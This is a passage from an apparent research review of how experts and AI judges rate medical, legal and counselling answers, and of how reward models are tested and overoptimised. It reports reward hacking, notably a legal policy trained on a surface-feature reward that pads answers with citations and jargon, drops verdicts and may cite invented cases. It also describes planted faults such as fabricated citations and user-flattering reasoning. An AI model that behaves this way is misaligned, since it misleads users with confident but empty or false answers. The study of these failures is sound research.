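| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
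| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

All the single-rater ICCs are below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. Even the ICC for correctness, which sounds like a matter of fact, was only 0.204.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for an answer typically lay from their mean. They report the most disagreement on suicide (an average deviation of 0.598 points) and self-harm (0.566), although the figure for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. Answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the lowest figure, 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but at 0.137 points it is small on a five-point scale.

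The interviews suggested three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A cared most about whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19. Psychiatrist B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive them away. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and averaged 3.64.

The negative alpha for boundaries came largely from one rule. C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that the advice came from an AI, not a professional. Few did, so C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. A was satisfied if an answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

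### Does averaging erase an expert's view?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these differences are principled and that averaging the views produces a compromise no psychiatrist holds. They recommend training methods that keep the views separate. They call their study an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

Their case is strongest for boundaries. The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is a 3, a grade that neither would give. Averaging has a different effect when answers are compared with one another. C gave 332 answers a 2, which adds the same amount to each one's total, so the average ranks them exactly as A and B do, even though C rated them all equally.

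The evidence for the rest of the conclusion is weaker. Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, so differences in their scores could reflect personal habit rather than outlook. The interviews came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have found reasons for their scores in hindsight. The study also didn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was, because nobody scored the same answer twice.

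The paper is also inconsistent about its harm scales. The methods section describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but the results treat psychiatrist C's average of 4.73 for severity of harm as a sign that C saw the most danger. If the methods section is right, C saw the least danger and was not consistently demanding.

The task also made disagreement more likely. The prompts were invented and each answer stood alone, so the psychiatrists had to guess who was reading. B told the interviewer, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with identical outlooks could therefore rate the same answer differently. The factors were also broad. Scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between them. C's rule, by contrast, would make a clear yes-or-no criterion. A and C would probably agree on whether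 an answer contains the reminder and disagree only about how much it should count.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a larger panel can improve reliability. The study used 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, with AI models playing both counsellor and client. Fifteen experts took part, and each session received eight to ten ratings. Single ratings were about as unreliable as the psychiatrists', with ICCs from 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five measures. The reported ICCs for averaged ratings were 0.79 to 0.84, which match the averaging formula for all 15 experts. Typically, however, only nine experts rated a session, and for nine the formula gives roughly 0.69 to 0.76. This is still well above the 0.53 that three psychiatrists achieved across all factors.

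By the same formula, Jafari and colleagues would have needed about 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 overall, and 42 to reach 0.80 on boundaries. Even then, a stable average would show only that another panel from the same profession would give similar scores, and that average could still combine several different outlooks.

The fifth measure in the counselling study was how the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing. Its reliability was low even when the experts' ratings were averaged, with an ICC of 0.03 for one expert and 0.30 for the average. The simulated clients resisted so little that the experts had almost nothing to rate.

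The panel did, however, rate overall quality clearly higher when GPT-4-turbo followed a structured counselling procedure than when it had minimal instructions, by 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16). Experts who disagree about single answers can still detect a change in the average, especially if the same people rate the answers before and after. This is encouraging for developers who want experts to watch for a fall in quality during training.

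### Noise or information?

Developers should collect more ratings and average them if disagreement is noise, but if it carries information about competing standards, averaging loses some of that information. HealthBench offers far more data on this question than a panel of three. Alongside its clinical conversations, it includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. Two physicians judged most of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion.

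In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases. Because 77% of all judgements were "met", chance alone would produce agreement about 65% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.37.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variation in the judgements. Differences in the physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4%, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency in each physician's own judgements. But their statistical model has no term for the answer being judged, so the remainder also includes ordinary differences in quality, such as whether an answer recommended an ambulance.

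The 2.4% figure contrasts with the half-point gap between psychiatrists A and C, and suggests that concrete yes-or-no criteria leave less room for a rater's general strictness to affect the scores. Physicians may still have competing outlooks, because one who is strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about expressions of uncertainty could look average overall.

Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. A separate group of physicians had marked which conversations lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and the odds of disagreement in those were 2.55 times as high as in conversations with no uncertainty. The odds were practically unchanged where medicine had no settled answer. This suggests that better questions would reduce disagreement more than additional raters would, but missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also could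 not predict well which cases would divide physicians. Their best model of surface features, such as length and wording, scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

Repeated ratings are another way to separate noise from stable differences. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) asked three physicians to compare answers on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. The study came from John Snow Labs, which was comparing its own medical models with GPT-4o. On factuality, single-rater intraclass correlations (ICCs) between the physicians ranged from −0.095 to 0.143, depending on the version. When the physicians repeated their ratings after two weeks, the ICCs with their earlier ratings were 0.93, 0.65 and 0.60, and about 83% of their labels stayed the same.

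These physicians agreed with themselves far more than with one another, so lapses of attention cannot explain most of their disagreement. But consistent disagreement doesn't have to reflect different principles, because people can be consistently wrong. If two doctors always disagree about whether a dose is safe, at least one is mistaken, and more opinions or a look at the evidence should help. Whether a chatbot must always say it is not a professional, however, is a question of policy. More ratings would show which view is more popular, but someone would still have to decide which one the reward should follow.

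### How the task changes agreement

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how much agreement depends on how raters are asked to judge the answers. They took 100 real patient questions, each with one answer from a physician and two from language models. Three physicians rated each answer as a whole and sentence by sentence. The second column of figures below uses the sentence ratings directly, and the third combines them into one verdict per answer.

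| Randolph's kappa | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

A physician can usually check a factual claim one sentence at a time, but must consider the whole answer to judge its relevance. Judging whether an answer communicates risks requires thinking of what is missing, and neither format made that judgement reliable. The agreement figures for correctness are also high partly because nearly all the sentences were correct and Randolph's kappa, unlike Cohen's, does not fall when one category dominates.

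Rating by sentence also changed which answers scored well. Physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole but 0.99 when rated by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked the whole answers down for being short. Sentence ratings took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239, but rating only three sentences gave similar results for about the same effort as rating the whole answer. However, sentence ratings can miss omissions. Raters may mark "Metformin is suitable" as correct even if the answer never mentions kidney function.

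Detailed instructions can produce good agreement even about suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a safety benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health. Six of the company's clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each, on five dimensions:

- whether the chatbot detected possible risk
- whether it asked about suicidal thoughts or safety
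- whether it guided the user to human care
- whether it was supportive
- whether it respected the limits of an AI

The clinicians gave their ratings using a form with 30 specific items, and the most serious fault on a dimension decided the result. Their agreement had an alpha of 0.77.

This is far higher than anything Jafari and colleagues found, but the results are not directly comparable. The VERA-MH raters shared an employer, trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They also read whole conversations instead of isolated answers. The rating form settled some of the disputes in advance. For example, it classed a failure to remind users that they were talking to an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so nobody had to choose between A's standard and C's. Even so, in 63 of the 229 disagreements between clinicians, one chose "best practice" and another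 "high potential for harm".

### Models compared with experts

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The experts chose the better of two answers to 25 questions in their own field, and GPT-4 did the same.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
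|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Chance agreement would be 50%. GPT-4's overall figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once. If so, telling the model to act as an expert may have changed the result on only one question per field. The explanations are more informative than the figures. They show that GPT-4 tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the experts often preferred short, plain answers. GPT-4 also overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models learn lay preferences because lay people supply most of the training comparisons.

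Newer judges with detailed instructions have done better. HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on individual criteria with those of physicians. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44. On the developers' measure, agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. Bologna and colleagues likewise found that, on correctness and relevance, GPT-4o agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. In the study by Chi and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5 were closer to the trained raters than lay people were, which is the opposite of what the 2024 comparison might suggest.

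The less physicians agree with one another, the less it means that a model agrees with them equally often. In CLEVER, Kocaman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings differed sharply from the physicians', and suspected that it favoured its own answers. Yet they also describe GPT-4o as preferring their company's small model. The physicians' agreement with one another on factuality was close to chance, so the study cannot establish whether GPT-4o or the physicians were at fault.

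The counselling study tested recent models against a more reliable standard, the average rating of a large expert panel. All four model judges scored overall quality much higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on a five-point scale. Raising every score by the same amount would not affect comparisons, but the judges also disagreed with the experts about which sessions were better.

| Average score for overall quality | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
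|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, minimal instructions | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo, structured procedure | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 preferred the minimal ones by about half a point, and Claude Opus 4.8 saw almost no difference. Used as a reward for overall quality, either GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 would have pushed a policy away from what the experts wanted. On narrower questions, such as empathy and partnership with the client, all four judges rated the structured sessions higher, as the experts did. There were only six sessions of each kind, so this is a warning more than a general result. Kiuchi and colleagues note that, in their stated reasons, the judges often praised respectful tone, orderly structure and quick planning where the experts saw shallow emotional reflection.

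The judges' consistency did not guarantee accuracy. When Kiuchi and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same sessions, the intraclass correlation between runs was as high as 0.96 on some measures.

### Equal agreement, different errors

Two judges can agree with experts equally often but affect training differently. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are harmful, and each judge agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100. The first judge passes ten harmful answers, so it would reward half of the harmful answers during training. The second rejects ten safe answers, which would mainly make the policy too cautious.

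In the VERA-MH study, Bentley and colleagues compared GPT-4o's 450 ratings with the three clinicians' ratings of each conversation, which gave 1,350 pairs. GPT-4o's alpha against the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. When they treated the model as one more rater, a fairer comparison with the clinicians' 0.77, alpha was 0.76. GPT-4o underestimated serious risk in 61 pairs and overestimated it in 53.

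Clinicians gave the rating "high potential for harm" 322 times, and GPT-4o chose a milder rating in 61 of those cases (19%). These underestimates are only 4.5% of all pairs, but the 19% figure is more useful for a reward model, which should never encourage answers that clinicians consider seriously dangerous.

Choosing a judge by overall agreement alone can also favour one that misses more serious failures. Of the four models that Bentley and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha against the consensus (0.82) but caught the fewest serious failures (82 out of 106). GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and caught 90. These differences are small, and the confidence intervals for alpha overlap.

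The gaps are larger on individual items. In 10% of their ratings for AI boundaries, clinicians chose "high potential for harm" because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental health condition. GPT-4o did so in 1.1% of its ratings. On guiding users to human care, GPT-4o was stricter than the clinicians more often than it was more lenient. A policy trained with GPT-4o as the judge might therefore learn to offer crisis resources at every opportunity while diagnosing users freely.

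### Agreement on answers that training changes

None of these studies trained a policy against the judge it tested. The answers came from people or existing models, so the agreement figures describe how each judge performs on those answers. Agreement can vary between chatbots even when none has been trained against the judge. With GPT-4o as the VERA-MH judge, alpha against the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3, though both estimates are rough because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot.

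Experts' agreement with one another can shift in the same way. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists disagreed more about boundaries in GPT-5's answers than in any other model's, with an average deviation of 0.92 points against 0.76 for Grok-4, the next highest. If training moves answers towards the kind that divide experts, their judgement becomes a less reliable reference just when developers need it to detect a decline.

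Training can also make a rare mistake common while the judge's results on the original answers stay the same, as in the earlier example of the authoritative but wrong answer. GPT-4o's tolerance of diagnoses is a weakness that could lead to this. Researchers can check for such a weakness before training by adding the fault to an otherwise good answer and seeing whether the score drops.

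## Tests of reward models on paired answers

A paired test uses two answers to the same question, one of which is already known to be better. Experts usually make that judgement, but a fixed procedure can make it when the answers can be checked against, for example, a calculation or the text of a statute. The reward model scores both answers, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy far below that means the reward model systematically gives higher scores to the worse answers.

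Some judges compare both answers directly and pick the better one. They can favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers often present each pair in both orders and average the results.

Accuracy is only informative if the two answers differ mainly in quality. If the better answers tend to be longer, a reward model that just gives longer answers higher scores will still be accurate. Matched pairs avoid this by keeping length and form the same.

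### Planted faults in legal answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which includes 784 matched pairs of answers on law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted in New York wrote or revised the questions and the good answers, drawing on model-written examples and existing legal tests. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault, and three law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The faulty answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones. Another 419 pairs come from a general test of instruction-following and are not specific to law.

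The researchers used 236 of the professional pairs to develop HARVE, a method for repairing reward models, and tested eight open reward models on the other 967 pairs. Average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1% with the general pairs included, and from 66.1% to 82.7% on the 548 professional pairs alone. GRM-Llama-3.2, which has 3 billion parameters, came fourth overall but last on the professional pairs.

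The table lists the eight professional faults, with accuracy across the eight reward models. The first example comes from the benchmark, and the others are invented.

| Fault | Example | Average accuracy | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, a fabricated case | 77% | 34–98% |
| Legalese padding | Adds a Latin maxim to a plain rule about deposits | 78% | 61–87% |
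| Citation inflation | Cites *Marbury v. Madison* on a landlord's duty to repair | 71% | 46–96% |
| Missing elements | Defines negligence without mentioning causation | 62% | 46–79% |
| Burden inversion | Requires the accused to prove his innocence | 97% | 87–100% |
| User-aligned reasoning | Favours the landlord because the landlord is asking | 84% | 51–99% |
| Safety disclaimers | Replaces the answer with advice to consult a lawyer | 87% | 64–99% |
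| Hedge stripping | Changes "the clause is likely void" to "the clause is void" | 60% | 21–77% |

Six of the eight models detected every reversed burden of proof, even though the reversal changes only a few words. This may be because the unchanged rest of the answer contradicted the reversal.

The two hardest faults, hedge stripping and missing elements, both involve leaving something out. GRM-Llama-3.2 had the lowest result, scoring the properly hedged answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.4%). It scored the unhedged answer higher in all 20 hedge-stripping pairs in HARVE's training set. Training a legal assistant with this reward model would probably teach it to sound certain about unsettled law.

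Larger models were not reliably better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did best on the professional pairs, but one with 3 billion was only 0.2 points behind. Each fault has 62 to 70 test pairs, so accuracy on any one fault is uncertain by roughly ten points either way.

Some of the pairs are also less clear-cut than the design suggests. Padding an answer with legalese leaves its legal content intact, so a reward model that prefers the padded answer is rewarding bad style rather than legal errors. In Liu and colleagues' sample pair, a tenant facing eviction asks about defences and procedural steps. The faulty answer cites a fabricated case, but it also omits the advice to file a court response on time and attend hearings. A reward model could prefer the good answer because it is more complete, without detecting the false citation.

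### Answers on Chinese law

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses naturally occurring mistakes instead of planted ones. (Franzone and colleagues gave the same name to a different benchmark, whose labels come from model judges.) Huang and colleagues collected answers from about 30 models to 41 kinds of task in Chinese law, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal training wrote rubrics based on reference answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the answers, except on a few tasks where a fixed rule did so.

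The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%. Five master's students in law checked the pairs, which took 560 hours. The researchers kept the 1,331 pairs on which the students agreed with the automatic scoring.

One question is what an authority should do if a company doesn't pay a fine. The better answer gives the surcharge as 3% of the fine per day, up to the amount of the fine. The worse answer is longer and has neatly numbered steps, but it says only that the surcharge is usually limited to some proportion of the fine.

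General-purpose models did best. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.9%, followed by other Claude and GPT models. Most models trained specifically to judge answers did worse. The best scored 78.3%, and several scored below 70%. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law, scored 74.7%. It judged answers about legal knowledge well (83.5%) but was close to chance on legal writing (54.8%).

Language may partly explain the weakness of the specially trained judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 on general questions. The version built on Meta's Llama scored 84.1%, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen scored 78.4%. On the Chinese legal pairs the order reversed: the Llama version scored 70.9% and the Qwen version 78.1%. Both have 8 billion parameters, so the Llama version's lower score could reflect weaker Chinese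 as well as weaker legal judgement.

The accuracies may also overstate how well the reward models judge answers. The better answers are a third longer on average, and nearly twice as long in tasks such as predicting a sentence, so a reward model that favoured length would often be right. The 10% rule and the students' check also removed many unclear pairs, whereas in training the reward model must score answers that are almost equally good.

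The labels are imperfect too. When two people independently judged 5% of the pairs, they agreed on 79% of those, or 84% with ties excluded. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than both figures, and some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

### The effect of a reference answer

Giving the judge a reference answer improved overall accuracy for all five models that Huang and colleagues tested both with and without one. Each cell in the table shows accuracy without the reference, then with it.

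| Judge | All tasks | Decisions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 → 91.8 | 87.5 → 96.1 | 82.7 → 85.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 → 88.7 | 78.9 → 93.9 | 77.4 → 83.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7 → 83.4 | 80.1 → 89.2 | 71.8 → 66.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 86.1 | 76.7 → 85.5 | 75.4 → 78.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 → 79.3 | 76.2 → 81.8 | 68.6 → 65.3 |

The gains on decisions are large because in almost half of these tasks, a model predicts a prison sentence and loses one point for each month by which its prediction differs from the reference. A judge that has the reference only needs to see which prediction is closer. For writing, the reference made two of the judges worse. A sound defence pleading can differ greatly from the reference, and a judge may wrongly penalise the differences.

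The size of the gain also depends on how the researchers made the labels. The rubrics came from the reference answers, so showing the judge a reference gives it part of the answer key. References are still useful for training if they are correct, but somebody has to write one for every training question.

The alternatives to supplying the reference helped less. Asking judges to write their own rubrics had little effect on most of them and lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy by nearly nine points. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on about 39,000 legal pairs labelled by GPT-5.2. Its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 79.0% when they trained it to give a written verdict, but was only 73.0% when they trained it to produce a single score. The untrained model reached 82.3% when given the reference.

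### Judging answers about medical images

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 1,026 questions about medical images. Each question had two answers, sampled from a pool produced by twelve models. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. OpenAI's o1 agreed with them most often, at 68.9%. Five models built for medicine scored between 51% and 58%, close to chance.

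Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are a poor guide to current judges. The pairs were harder in one respect than those in LegalRewardBench, because Ding and colleagues did not require a clear gap in quality between the two answers. They report little about how far the doctors agreed. In a check of 84 uncertain cases, at least two of the three doctors always agreed, which was inevitable with only two answers to choose from.

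### Scoring single steps in medical reasoning

A model can reach the right diagnosis through unsound reasoning. In one example from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the fifth step of the reasoning contains an invented blood test result, but the patient's tumour is still identified correctly. A reward based only on the diagnosis would give this answer full marks. Process reward models are meant to prevent this by scoring each step separately.

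MedPRMBench tests whether models can tell sound medical reasoning from faulty reasoning. It has 6,500 test questions, each with one sound chain of reasoning and one with planted errors of up to 14 types. Two physicians independently marked the faulty steps in a sample of 1,000 chains. Their agreement (a kappa of 0.69) was much higher than the roughly 0.37 for physicians in HealthBench, but their task was narrower because they judged single steps in chains with planted errors.

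Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material, but Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They excluded 1,600 questions where the correction lacked that support, so the test may be missing some of the errors that doctors notice but models don't.

The main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising correct ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 75.4%, among the models that Zheng and colleagues tested with prompts alone. But a model can catch many errors simply by marking most steps as faulty. QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of faulty steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps in the same chains. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, did the reverse, accepting 96.4% of correct steps and catching 9.7% of faulty ones. If they were used to provide rewards, QwQ-32B would penalise most steps, including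 correct ones, and Meditron3-8B would let most errors through.

Zheng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model on 6,870 separate questions of the same kind. It scored 86.6% but still missed some types of error far more often than others.

| Type of error | Share of faulty steps detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 97.5% |
| Alternative solutions dismissed | 96.8% |
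| Wrong medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

As with the legal faults, omissions were among the hardest to detect. Adding examples of missing safety checks to the training data raised detection of these omissions by about 20 points compared with a control set of the same size. This suggests developers can reduce such a weakness once they know about it, although the errors here were planted and real omissions may be less regular.

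The researchers also used the trained model, which had done very well on the benchmark, to select from 64 candidate answers to medical exam questions. In five of six comparisons, choosing the answer with the best-scoring reasoning did worse than choosing the most common answer. Using the scores to weight the votes did help, but by no more than 1.1 percentage points.

### Why test scores predict training poorly

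Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied this problem across 14 reward models. They used only mathematics problems, so that disagreement about what counts as a good answer could not explain the results. Scores on existing paired tests were only weakly related to the quality of the answers obtained when the reward models were used for best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found a weak positive link, and reported that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies.

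To find out why, Kim and colleagues measured overoptimisation directly. They generated 1,024 answers to each problem and tracked how the reward and the share of correct answers changed as they selected from more of them. They scored each reward model by the gap between these two curves, relative to the area under the curve for correct answers. Reward models with smaller gaps generally produced better policies. But measuring the gap took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so they looked for paired tests that would predict it with less computation.

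The table gives results for some of the 16 designs they tried. The last column, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in overoptimisation across reward models that the test score accounts for.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer or answers | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
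| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Gemma2-27B | 0.50 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench, a widely used general test, uses the first design for mathematics. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens, against 407 for GPT-4o's versions, while the wrong answers tend to be wordy. A reward model can therefore pass by recognising the style of each source, without checking the mathematics. Using several wrong answers from different models makes this harder. It also makes the test more like selection, because a reward model fails the question if it overrates even one wrong answer.

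Even a well-designed test has a fixed set of answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on such a test can mislead when the policy's own answers differ from those in the test.

The match between reward model and policy also matters. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that benchmark scores helped identify the bad ones but hardly separated the rest. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. When the reward model and the policy had different starting models, however, even reward models with top scores often failed to improve the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different set of questions.

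Benchmark scores are more useful for predicting best-of-n selection from a few answers. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models. Huang and colleagues had ten judges choose from four answers to legal questions, and the judges' ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking on LegalRewardBench. But the test used only 100 questions, and the best judge raised the average score by 3.3 points, from 51.0 to 54.3.

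Selecting from so few answers is also gentle optimisation. For best-of-n, the usual formula for the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives about 0.6 for 4 answers, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,024. A reward model can rank a handful of ordinary answers well and still fail when selection or training pushes much further.

Neither legal benchmark has all the features that worked best in mathematics. RewardHackBench controls length well, but GPT-5-mini wrote all of the benchmark's faulty professional answers. LegalRewardBench has answers from many models, but the better answers are longer. Both benchmarks compare only two answers at a time.

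Low scores are still a useful warning. A developer has good reason to reject a reward model that rates unhedged legal advice higher in 55 of 70 pairs.

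## Training against fixed formulas and automatic metrics

Paired tests can reveal a reward model's mistakes, but a training run is needed to see how those mistakes affect a policy. The simplest training experiments use rewards that a program computes by counting words or comparing an answer with a reference text. Because these rewards are not learned from people's preferences, the experiments show how training exploits a faulty proxy, but not which faults a learned preference model would have. However, researchers can read the formula, so they can often work out why the score rose.

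### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built a deliberately bad reward for legal answers. It counts citations, legal terms and words, and takes no account of whether the answer is right. For each count, the formula subtracts the starting model's average, divides by its standard deviation and limits the result to between −3 and 3. The reward is

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

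where $\tilde{c}$, $\tilde{l}$ and $\tilde{w}$ are the adjusted counts of citations, legal terms and words. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes/no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reference judgement here is simply the answer key.

| 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
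|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave a verdict in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when there was a verdict | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

A missing verdict counts as wrong, and 10.9% × 65.7% is 7.2%, so the missing verdicts account for the whole fall in accuracy. On a question about a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force if one provision is invalid, the starting model correctly replied "Answer: Yes". The trained policy wrote 203 words explaining severability without giving a verdict.

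A length limit makes the result hard to interpret. In both training and testing, answers were cut off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 190 words, but the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words. The average answer grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half and 256 at the end. Because the verdict had to come last, an answer that was cut off lost its verdict.

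The policy may have learned to avoid verdicts, or it may only have learned to write until the limit cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell which. Testing the trained policy with a higher limit would show which explanation is right. If the limit is the cause, the policy might still give sound verdicts with more room.

The higher accuracy among completed answers is weak evidence that the policy kept its legal ability. The policy got 23 of 35 verdicts right, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 79%. More than half of the 35 came from two of the 16 tasks, and the starting model had also done better than average on those two. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained policy gave only five verdicts and got one right.

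Accuracy on those 84 questions fell early in training, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose by 0.26. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. At step 45, the logged KL divergence was 0.007 and the coefficient was 0.02, which gives a penalty of about 0.00015. Even if the logged divergence is a per-token average, the total penalty for a 150-token answer would be only about 0.02.

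Sahoo and Shenk also try to prove that withholding the verdict is the optimal response to any reward of this kind, but their proof shows only that it is one of the optimal responses. The proof assumes that a policy can write equally long and citation-filled text with or without a verdict. Because the reward depends only on those features, the two kinds of text score the same. Withholding the verdict scores strictly higher only than policies that sometimes give very short answers, and those lose because they are short. A policy that wrote 190 words of legal prose and then gave a verdict would do just as well. The proof therefore explains why the reward did nothing to preserve the verdict, but not why training removed it, which the length limit could explain.

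The extra citations are hard to assess too. In the answers to the 84 questions, an extraction program found 12 case names, five of them "Boxx v. Long". All 12 passed an automatic plausibility check, but for a bare case name the check requires only that each party's name has at least three letters. Some of the cases may be real. The program shortened names, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*. Without a search of a case database, the number of invented cases remains unknown.

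Sahoo and Shenk propose several fixes but tested none of them. One is to put the verdict first and stop rewarding length well before the limit. Another is to add a reward for correct verdicts. They estimate that its weight would have to exceed about 2, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores −1.1 on surface features while answers late in training averaged about 1.0. With a smaller weight, a long answer with no verdict could still outscore a correct one-line reply.

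The study used one model, one random seed and a reward that no careful developer would choose. It shows how completely training can sacrifice something the reward leaves out, but not how often this happens with more sensible rewards.

### What the radiology metrics measure

Research on chest X-rays uses more realistic rewards. Large collections pair each X-ray with a radiologist's report, so a program can score a generated report by comparing it with the original. The most common metrics compare different aspects of the reports.

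| Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|
| CheXpert F1 and CheXbert F1 | Labels for 14 categories, such as pneumonia, that a labelling program assigns to each report |
| RadGraph F1 | The body parts and observations in each report, and the relations between them |
| GREEN | Matching findings and clinically significant errors, as identified by a language model |
| BLEU-4 | Shared runs of one to four words |
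| BERTScore | The meaning of words in context, as represented by a language model |
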